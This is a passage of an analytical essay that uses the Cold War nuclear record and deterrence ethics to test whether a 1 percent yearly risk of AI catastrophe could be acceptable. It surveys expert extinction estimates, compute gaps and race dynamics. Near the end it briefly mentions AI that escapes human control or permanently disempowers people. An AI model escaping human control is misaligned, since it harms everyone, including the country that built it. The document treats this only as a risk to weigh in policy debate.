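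President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In July a Russian ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the United States for the treaty's end. He said Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads but was ready to put stored ones back into service, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026). By late September the two sides had not begun negotiating a replacement. The Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

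On November 19, 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused to negotiate cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

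Each government can again blame a rival. American planners worry about facing Russia and a growing Chinese force at the same time, and China points to the thousands of warheads the other two have. Putin's offer to keep to New START's limits for another year would not have solved this, and it came without inspections because Russia had suspended its part in the treaty's checks in 2023. But the United States would have given up little by accepting, and it could have kept seeking a better agreement during that year.

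### How much of the risk was compelled

Once one side had the bomb, the other was more or less compelled to get some kind of deterrent. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard it would have been to avoid this, and Ukraine's experience shows that the fear of being defenseless was not foolish. Governments had much more choice about how many weapons to build, how powerful to make them and how quickly they could be launched. The United States could have held back on any of these and still been able to destroy the Soviet Union.

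Lundgren's estimates give a rough idea of what this meant for the yearly risk. He put the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 44 percent from crises and mishaps together, and at 35 percent from mishaps alone. The remaining chance, from crises, is

$$1-\frac{1-0.44}{1-0.35}\approx 14\%$$

Over his 44 years, that averages about 0.3 percent a year from crises and 1 percent a year from mishaps. Most of the crisis risk came from having deterrents at all, since two countries with small forces and no need to launch quickly could still have stumbled into a crisis like the one over Cuba. Most of the mishap risk came from keeping forces ready to launch on warning. On these figures, up to three-quarters of the total risk was chosen rather than forced by an adversary.

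That is probably too high, since without the Petrov incident the share falls to about half. The Soviet Union also had fewer submarines safely hidden at sea, so it had more reason than the United States to fear losing its weapons in a first strike. An adversary forced perhaps about half of the yearly risk, and a much smaller part of the damage a war would have done.

The United States could not have removed the other half of the risk by itself, because it did not control how quickly Soviet officers would react to a warning. But it could have given them less reason to hurry, for example by keeping its missile submarines farther from the Soviet coast, which would have made Americans safer too.

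## Whether bearing a risk means accepting it

An adversary imposed perhaps half of the yearly risk of nuclear war, so a defender of the benchmark argument could base it on the other half. Governments chose to run that part of the risk and their citizens lived with it, which might show that at least this much was acceptable. This reply depends on the reliability of revealed preference, the method of inferring which risks people find acceptable from the risks they already live with. Chauncey Starr gave the method its best-known form, and critics tested it within a decade.

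### Starr's method

Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear reactors. In 1969 he wanted to determine empirically how safe a technology has to be. For each of several activities, he compared the death rate with the estimated benefit in dollars. He assumed that accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to guide later decisions.

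His most famous result was that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than imposed risks with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to use the risk of dying from disease as a rough yardstick for other risks.

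Nuclear war fits this pattern badly. If a full-scale war would have killed half of all Americans and had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, each American's yearly risk of dying in one was 1 in 200. The Health and Safety Executive puts the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining, and at 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend. The average American's yearly risk of dying from disease in the 1960s was also a little under 1 in 100. By that yardstick, 1 in 200 would be acceptable for a voluntary risk. But nuclear war was an imposed risk for nearly everyone, and the estimated risk was 500 times the limit for imposed risks, which would be 1,000 times stricter, at 1 in 100,000.

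Either Americans accepted an unusually large imposed risk or they bore it without accepting it. Starr's method can't distinguish between these, because it counts any risk that people go on bearing as accepted. A supporter of deterrence could also argue that its benefits were unusually large. Under the cube rule, a benefit only eight times as large would justify a risk about 500 times as large.

Starr met a similar difficulty when he considered the Vietnam War. Averaged over the whole population, the risk of dying in the war was close to the risk from disease, and he thought this might be a reasonable balance if society expected some long-range benefit. But he noted that Americans of military age who served there faced about ten times their normal death rate. Many of them were draftees. Starr also cautioned that "authorities or dogma" could influence which imposed risks the public accepts,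 which is a serious problem for evidence from the Cold War.

### What the critics found

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data. Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from miners, whose wages rose with the danger of their work. But a miner in a safe mine would still earn a wage. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for ordinary work, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay, rather than to its cube.

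Starr's other data did not support a cubic relationship between risk and benefit either. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. For imposed risks, it rose with the sixth power, but that fit used only three data points because Otway and Cohen excluded natural hazards, which have no benefit to measure. The two curves crossed, so the factor of 1,000 between them could not hold at every level of benefit. To justify a risk 500 times as large, deterrence would need about 3 times the benefit under the sixth-power rule, 32 times under the 1.8th-power rule, and 500 times if risk and benefit rise in proportion.

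The benefits were also uncertain. Starr put the value of electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while another reasonable method gave $100. Since estimates for electricity can differ by a factor of ten, economists are unlikely to agree about the benefits of deterrence.

Otway and Cohen raised a more basic objection, that accident statistics measure how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it was when they chose it. This applies especially well to nuclear war, for which there were no such statistics. People also take risks for prestige and other social reasons, so the physical danger may have little to do with their choice.

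Starr assumed that society had already found an acceptable balance between risks and benefits. Psychologists tested this by asking people directly. In a 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They thought most of the current risks were too high. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that later studies consistently found the same thing. If people can live with risks they consider too high, bearing a risk is poor evidence of accepting it.

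These surveys supported Starr on one point, since people were willing to tolerate more risk from activities they saw as more beneficial. But besides whether a risk was voluntary, they cared whether they could control it, whether it was familiar or potentially catastrophic, and whether its burdens fell fairly. Dread was especially important, and the more of it a hazard aroused, the more people wanted the government to reduce the risk. Nuclear war has nearly all the features that made people less tolerant of a risk, so they would probably accept less risk from it than from a familiar hazard that killed as many people in an average year.

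Surveys have the opposite weakness from behavior, because respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up for it. Someone who tells an interviewer that cars should be safer may refuse to pay for a safer car. League members were also not typical Americans. The surveys still show that we can't assume the current level of a risk is the acceptable one, though they don't establish what the acceptable level is.

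British regulators built this distinction into their rules. Under its framework, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) refuses risks that are too great and requires no further action on those that are already small enough. Anyone responsible for a risk between these levels must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, considering the cost. Keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, after submarines had made retaliation secure, would be hard to defend under that rule. HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing the framework and did not intend to change its principles.

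### Four conditions for acceptance

It is reasonable to say that people accept a risk if they know roughly how large it is, have a real alternative, and get a benefit in return, and if whoever makes the decision has the authority to make it for them. Deterrence met these conditions to very different degrees for different people:

| Who bore the risk | Knowledge | Real alternative | Authority to decide for them | Benefit |
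|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Partial | For about half the risk | Mostly, through elections | Probably |
| Soviet citizens | Unclear | For less than half | No | Probably |
| People in neutral states | Partial | None of their own | No | Possibly |
| Future generations | None | None | No | Possibly |

Two of the conditions, public knowledge and alternatives, were discussed earlier. Americans understood the danger in general terms but did not know the record of accidents, and their government could have run a smaller risk. The other two conditions need more explanation.

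A government often has to impose risks on some people for the good of others. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live nearby while much of the benefit goes to people farther away. It concludes that public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes should settle such questions, rather than experts alone. Starr similarly thought that a technical expert's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025).

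The United States partly met this standard. Voters elected the presidents and members of Congress who kept the arsenal, and in the 1980s they could vote for candidates who opposed parts of it. But officials made many decisions about alert levels and acceptable accidents in secret, so voters could not judge them.

No election in the United States could give its government authority over people in Sweden or India. Dworkin (1985) points out in *Nuclear Intentions* that people in other countries who would suffer from fallout or a nuclear winter are noncombatants on any view. The argument that citizens share some responsibility for their government's threats is doubtful for Soviet citizens, who lived under a dictatorship, and doesn't apply at all to people in neutral countries.

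Neutral countries might also have suffered most of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. NATO and Russia together have about 1.1 billion people, so at least four-fifths of the dead would live elsewhere. Some scientists doubt that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate that severely, so the estimate may be too high. Shulman and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions.

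Many neutral countries objected to the risk of nuclear war. In 1961 the UN General Assembly voted 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions, to declare that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter. The United States voted against the resolution and kept its nuclear policy. Countries do impose some risks on each other without permission, through air pollution or reactors near a border, and this is not always wrong. But the risk from nuclear war was much larger, and neutral countries had no practical way to refuse it.

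Neutral countries may also have benefited from nuclear deterrence if it prevented a third world war. According to Weiner (2023), the US government's Nuclear Posture Review credits deterrence with a significant decline in deaths from war, and historians often credit it with the absence of direct war between the superpowers. But it is hard to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from other causes of peace, and the superpowers still fought or armed one side in wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. A benefit also wouldn't have given the nuclear powers the authority to impose the risk. A surgeon who operates on someone without asking has wronged them even if the operation was likely to help.

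Future generations can't consent to anything, so requiring their consent would rule out almost every large decision. A more reasonable test is whether governments gave those generations' interests proper weight. There is little sign that they did, since the studies and debates from the period were mostly about deaths among people then alive.

### How an adversary changes the acceptable risk

Suppose a government wants to know whether its deterrent is worth the risk. Let *p* be the yearly chance of nuclear war if it keeps the deterrent and *r* the chance if it gives it up. Without the deterrent, there is also a yearly chance *q* that the rival dominates the country without a nuclear war. Let *W* be the loss from a war, *D* the loss from domination, and *B* the value of any other yearly benefits, such as savings on conventional forces.

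The expected yearly loss is *pW* − *B* with the deterrent and *rW* + *qD* without it. Keeping the deterrent is better if the first is smaller than the second:

$$pW-B<rW+qD$$

Dividing by *W* and rearranging gives the highest risk of war that would be worth running:

$$p<r+\frac{qD+B}{W}$$

Suppose someone believes that giving up the deterrent would leave a 0.1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war and a 5 percent yearly chance of domination, that a war would be five times as bad as domination, and that there are no other benefits. The highest risk of war they could accept to keep the deterrent is then 0.1 + 5 × 0.2, or 1.1 percent a year. They could support deterrence at a risk of 1 percent, even though they would refuse the same risk if no rival threatened them.

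The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions. Here *r* is 0.1 percent and *B* is zero except in the last row, where there is no rival, so *r* and *q* are both zero:

| Yearly chance of domination | How bad domination is, compared with war | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | One-fifth as bad | 1.1% |
| 1% | One-fifth as bad | 0.3% |
| 5% | One-fiftieth as bad | 0.2% |
| 5% | Equally bad | 5.1% |
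| No rival | Does not apply | *B*/*W* |

History is only a rough guide to how bad Soviet domination would have been. Poland and Czechoslovakia regained their independence after about four decades of it, while a country could not recover as easily from a full-scale nuclear war. This suggests domination was a much smaller loss. But Stalin's government had killed millions of its own citizens, so people in 1950 had reason to fear something worse than what Eastern Europe experienced in the 1970s.

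Without an adversary, only the weapons' other benefits can justify the risk. If a war would cost as much as 50 years of national income, and those benefits were worth 1 percent of national income each year, the limit would be 0.02 percent a year. The limit in the first example was 55 times higher, though the person's values are the same.

A government that keeps its deterrent therefore shows, at most, that it thinks the risk of war is below the whole limit. Its choice does not show how much of that limit comes from the rival and how much from other benefits.

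The same reasoning applies to decisions about how large or how ready to make the force. Suppose keeping missiles ready to launch on warning raises the risk of war by half a percentage point a year. If war is five times as bad as domination, keeping them ready is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of domination by at least 2.5 percentage points. That is half the protection the deterrent provides in the first example, and far more than a faster launch could plausibly add for a country with submarines safely at sea.

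The limit also depends on whose losses the government counts. If including neutral countries triples the loss from war and leaves the loss from domination unchanged, the limit falls from 1.1 to about 0.4 percent. A policy can therefore be worth the risk for Americans but not for the world as a whole.

### One government's choice and a joint choice

The formula treats the rival's weapons as fixed, which makes sense for one government deciding alone. But the other government can do the same calculation. If the yearly risk is 1 percent and both have a limit of 1.1 percent, each is right to keep its weapons as long as the other does, because the other's weapons are the threat that justifies its own.

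The two governments could do better together. Suppose both gave up their weapons under an agreement. Because one might later rearm or start a conventional war, suppose each would still face an expected yearly loss equal to a 0.2 percent chance of nuclear war, a fifth of the loss under mutual deterrence. Neither government can get this result alone, so each can be forced to bear the risk of deterrence even though the two could have refused it together.

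The obvious obstacle is cheating. If *c* is the chance that the rival secretly keeps its weapons, the expected loss from the agreement is 0.2 percent if the rival complies and 1.1 percent if it cheats, in the same units. The agreement is better than deterrence if

$$0.2(1-c)+1.1c<1.0$$

This holds for any chance of cheating below about 89 percent. Governments in the Cold War were far less trusting than that. Their caution suggests that they thought the risk of war was well below 1 percent, or that domination was more likely or worse than in the example. If the risk under deterrence were 0.3 percent, for instance, the agreement would be worthwhile only if the chance of cheating were below 11 percent. Governments may also not have reasoned this way.

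This calculation makes the benchmark argument harder to defend. Even leaders who put the risk of war at 1 percent a year may have rejected disarmament only because they expected a disarmed country to be at the mercy of a cheating rival.

Jointly refusing the risk would not have required complete disarmament. Most of the possible agreements, such as limits on warheads or on how close each country's submarines could patrol to the other's coast, would have left both countries able to retaliate. A government would have gained much less by cheating on these agreements than by cheating on complete disarmament, so they required less trust.

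### The ethics of deterrence

Expected losses do not settle whether deterrence was morally acceptable. Critics commonly argue that deterrence is wrong even if the weapons are never used, because it requires an intention to destroy cities and it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do.

Some people reply that a government could threaten only limited strikes on military targets. Jeff McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) rejects this, arguing that in almost every realistic case a limited threat deters only because the fighting might escalate. McMahan assumes that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways deterrence has to threaten. He acknowledges that some people disagreed, including the bishop of London at the time.

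The philosopher Gregory Kavka denied that a wrong act always makes the intention wrong. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he described "Special Deterrent Situations", which meet four conditions:

1. A government probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
2. The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The retaliation would do no more than roughly as much harm as the attack.
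4. Retaliating would be wrong if the attack happened anyway.

Kavka argued that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong, because forming the intention is what prevents the attack. Dworkin disagreed, holding that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no further justification. On this view the threat is harder to justify, because anyone who defends it must also defend the retaliation.

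Kavka's third condition originally compared only the amounts of harm, so a threat could pass even if it made war quite likely. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he revised it to require that the probabilities and amounts of harm together "substantially favor" having the intention. This is close to requiring *p* to be well below the limit in the formula. The government must also be both reasonable and correct about the situation. Kavka's defense therefore depends on a real threat from a rival and does not support running a similar risk without one.

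The theologian Paul Ramsey had objected to this way of thinking in the 1960s. He imagined a city that ended reckless driving by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Even if nobody died, this would be a terrible way to prevent accidents. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a threat is justified if it works. It is less convincing against Kavka, because a city has other ways to make its roads safer, while a government facing a nuclear-armed rival may have no alternative to threats.

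Douglas Lackey argued that deterrence failed even when judged by its consequences. By his reckoning, it was justified only if the chance of a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence was less than one-fifteenth the chance of a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States, and he did not believe it was. If disarmament carried a 3 percent yearly chance of a one-sided attack, for example, deterrence would have to keep the yearly chance of a two-sided war below 0.2 percent.

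The formula treats a war as equally bad whether or not both sides are armed. Lackey's ratio corrects this but leaves out domination without an attack. Adding the earlier 5 percent chance of domination, with a loss one-fifth as large as that from war, raises the limit from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. So the disagreement is largely about what the Soviet Union would have done to a disarmed United States, which nobody could test. Lackey later argued instead that deterrence is wrong because it exposes innocent people to a serious risk of death, whatever the totals.

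Robert Goodin thought such comparisons were impossible because nobody knew the odds. He argued that governments should not gamble on probabilities they can't reliably estimate, and should prefer policies that make the worst outcome impossible. If one side disarms, a nuclear war between two armed superpowers cannot happen. Kavka also thought the odds were too uncertain for an ordinary calculation, but he thought it was rational, when choosing between two such possible disasters, to pick the policy less likely to end in any disaster. If the risk of war under deterrence were 1 percent and the risk of domination without it were 5 percent, Kavka's rule would favor deterrence, while Goodin's would favor disarmament.

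Neither rule is fully convincing. Under Goodin's, a country would have to accept near-certain domination to remove a tiny chance of war. Kavka's doesn't account for how much worse one disaster is than the other, so it is reasonable only if the two are fairly close in severity.

McMahan (1986) argued that asking whether it is better to be Red or dead is too narrow, because it leaves out people in other countries and everyone who might live later. He compared nuclear war with Soviet domination for all of these people and thought the two were far from equally bad. He also defended the assumption that humanity's survival is of the utmost moral importance. His premises favor giving up American nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

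How much future generations change the limit depends on whether a war could end human history. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5 percent and the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 0.1 percent. On these figures, about one full-scale war in 50 would permanently destroy that potential. If someone thinks this would be 1,000 times worse than an ordinary full-scale war, the average loss from a war becomes about 21 times larger, and the limit in the first example falls from 1.1 to about 0.15 percent. Permanent domination by a totalitarian government would also harm future generations, so the limit should fall less for anyone who considers that likely.

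Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments can't base policy on this kind of argument, because many citizens don't believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They argue that the risk of death to people alive now already justifies spending much more to prevent nuclear wars and other catastrophes. Their argument avoids the dispute about future people, but a government could follow their advice and still run a risk that McMahan would consider far too high.

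The US Catholic bishops took a position between Kavka's and Lackey's in their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. Scott Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) quotes their "strictly conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence" as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. The bishops opposed attacks on civilians and the first use of nuclear weapons. They thought it was sufficient to have the weapons needed to deter, and they rejected the pursuit of superiority. Although they used the word "acceptance", their position was closer to what British regulators call toleration, because it required governments to keep reducing the danger.

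The bishops were following Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament. In a 2014 paper, the Vatican argued that the nuclear powers were treating deterrence as permanent and that the policy no longer had a firm moral basis. In 2017, Pope Francis condemned both possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them, and the Vatican ratified a new treaty banning them. In Hiroshima in 2019, he called possessing them immoral. The Church's earlier acceptance of deterrence had depended on progress toward disarmament, so the Vatican could withdraw it without deciding that war had become more likely.

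## Comparing the nuclear record with AI

Kavka and the Catholic bishops defended nuclear deterrence as a response to a hostile rival that already had the weapons. What the nuclear record shows about AI therefore depends largely on whether a rival is forcing anyone to build it. It also depends on how similar the two risks are in size and severity.

### How writers on AI use the nuclear record

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite Kennedy's odds as a warning about competition, which they think pushed both superpowers into a danger neither wanted. Like several other writers, they add the word "nuclear" when giving the odds. They believe luck, more than wisdom, saved humanity from nuclear war, and they do not want to rely on it again with AI.

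Others use the comparison to convey how serious the danger is. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* criticizes this as the kind of all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. It argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, because its harms would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways.

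Some officials see the nuclear record as a model to copy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build highly capable AI. Khlaaf and Myers West draw the opposite lesson from the strict safety limits that engineers set for nuclear technology during the Cold War.

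None of these writers argues that a 1 percent yearly risk from AI is acceptable because people lived with a similar risk of nuclear war, and no other named author seems to have defended that conclusion in print. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, but they claim only that rivals *will* run such risks, which they consider a reason for alarm. The benchmark argument is therefore best treated as hypothetical. It is still worth testing because some estimates of the two risks are very close.

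### The two risks in one unit

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years is

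$$1-0.9^{1/10}\approx 1.05\%$$

a year, almost the same as Hellman's central figure for nuclear war.

Most other estimates have no time limit, so converting them requires guessing one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

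| Estimate | Yearly risk if it covers 10 years | Yearly risk if it covers 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, 5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Hubinger, over 10% | Over 1.05% | Does not apply |
| Bengio, 20% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Amodei, 10–25% | 1.05–2.8% | 0.14–0.38% |

The choice of period changes the yearly figure about sevenfold. The same survey asked about extinction within 100 years, and the mean answer of 14.4 percent works out to only 0.16 percent a year.

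*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates of AI risk ranging from almost zero to 99.9 percent, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people have also become more worried about the near future. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

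Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are even less certain than the nuclear ones. Decades without a nuclear war at least rule out a risk of 10 percent a year, but a few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence about future systems, because those systems will be more capable than the ones people have used safely so far.

A yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the danger from AI. The risk of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist, while much of the risk from AI might come in the few years when developers first build systems that outperform people. If the danger then ended, the total would stay at 10 percent. A risk of 1.05 percent a year for a century comes to 65 percent, so a person could reasonably accept the 10 percent risk and refuse the 65 percent one. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect some of the risks from AI to continue long after the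 first such system is built.

### How bad each catastrophe would be

Scouras argues that nuclear war could kill billions of people and set civilization back centuries, but that it is not an extinction risk. After the early fear of igniting the atmosphere, people worried in the 1950s that fallout would poison the whole planet, but scientists later found that it was limited in how far it spread and how long it lasted. In the 1970s people worried that a war would destroy the ozone layer. Since the 1980s the main concern has been nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Scouras writes that few scientists consider even this an extinction threat, and he sees "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth.

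Researchers still disagree about how many people a nuclear winter would kill. The answer depends on how much of each city burns, how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, how long it stays there, and how well countries could share the remaining food. Scouras notes that the Pentagon leaves nuclear winter out of its planning, partly because of these uncertainties. The US National Academies reviewed the science in 2025 and found large gaps.

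The table compares average deaths per year for two kinds of nuclear war and for human extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite the estimate of 5.5 billion deaths for a war followed by severe famine. The 300 million deaths for a war without severe famine are an assumption.

| Catastrophe | Deaths | Yearly risk | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war without severe cooling | 300 million | 1% | 3 million |
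| Nuclear war with severe cooling | 5.5 billion | 1% | 55 million |
| Extinction from AI | 8.2 billion | 1.05% | 86 million |

If only people alive today count, extinction is 27 times as bad as the smaller war but 1.5 times as bad as the larger one. The difference is far greater if future generations also count, because the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild. So even if people did accept a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war, that would not show that they accept the same risk of extinction.

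Hubinger's estimate covers human extinction, but many estimates of AI risk also include outcomes that people would survive, such as permanently losing control over their future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several possible catastrophes, including a small group using AI to take over the world and a country starting a war to stop another from getting powerful AI first. Such a war could be nuclear, so the risk from AI may include some risk of nuclear war.

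People would bear the risk from AI on top of the nuclear risk. Two independent risks of about 1 percent a year add up to about 2 percent. If the nuclear record justified a risk of 1 percent a year from every new technology, ten technologies would together carry a risk of almost 10 percent a year. Nobody has argued that the Cold War made a risk that high acceptable.

### The case that AI is a compelled risk

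Supporters of racing usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind it:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
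3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Other countries are racing, or soon will be.

If all four are true, a country that holds back risks losing its independence, much as a disarmed country might have in the Cold War. American officials have adopted at least part of this view. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake.

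AI already has strategic value. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and he concluded that AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. In a November essay, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

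The race is also close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year could expect its competitors to overtake it. In June, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

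### The case that it is a choice

An American government that gave up its atomic bombs in 1950 would have faced a nuclear-armed rival. No country has AGI yet, so governments have no such weapon to deter and instead fear what a rival might build later. This makes AI more like the Manhattan Project or the hydrogen bomb program, when the people in charge probably had more choice than they felt they had.

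The United States also has a large lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its chips could draw, and from that how many chips it held. Their estimate is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

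This compares two sites, but the gap in chip production is also wide. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all American data centers at 56 gigawatts and China's at more than 24, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But these figures measure electrical power, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, nearly as much as Colossus 2, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Foreign governments could restrict that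 access, so it depends partly on what China's rivals allow.

The United States' lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, the United States has only months to spare for extra safety work. Racing faster might not lengthen the lead much, because rivals can copy ideas or steal a finished model, much as Soviet spies stole bomb designs from Los Alamos.

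Competition between American companies is a weaker excuse. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors but faces no military threat. This competition alone does not compel the country to accept the risk from AI in the way that the Cold War compelled it to accept nuclear risk, and the American government could slow all of its companies at once. A single company may still reason that if it stopped alone, a less careful competitor would take its place.

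### What Anthropic's delay shows

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic could therefore slow down without an agreement with its competitors, which is evidence against the claim that companies have no choice at all.

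The delay may not have set Anthropic back much, however. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The group estimates that keeping this rule throughout the fastest period of progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are small steps, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

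Only one of Amodei's reasons for building AI, keeping authoritarian states from building it first, is about compulsion. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he means this, he does not think the threat from authoritarian states would justify building AI that he believed was unsafe.

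Lifland and his colleagues would go much further. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly argues that ending the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. On this view, as with nuclear weapons, each country is partly forced to take the risk when it acts alone, but would not have to if the countries acted together.

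### Two models of the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. These are one country's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that supporters of racing underestimate the danger to the winner. Racing leaves less time for safety research and for society to adapt, and AI that escapes human control would harm the country that built it too. They also doubt that being first would bring complete domination. Suppose a race by either side, or by both, exposes each country to a risk of catastrophe that is worth 1.5 points:

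| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Country races | 2.5 | 0.5 |

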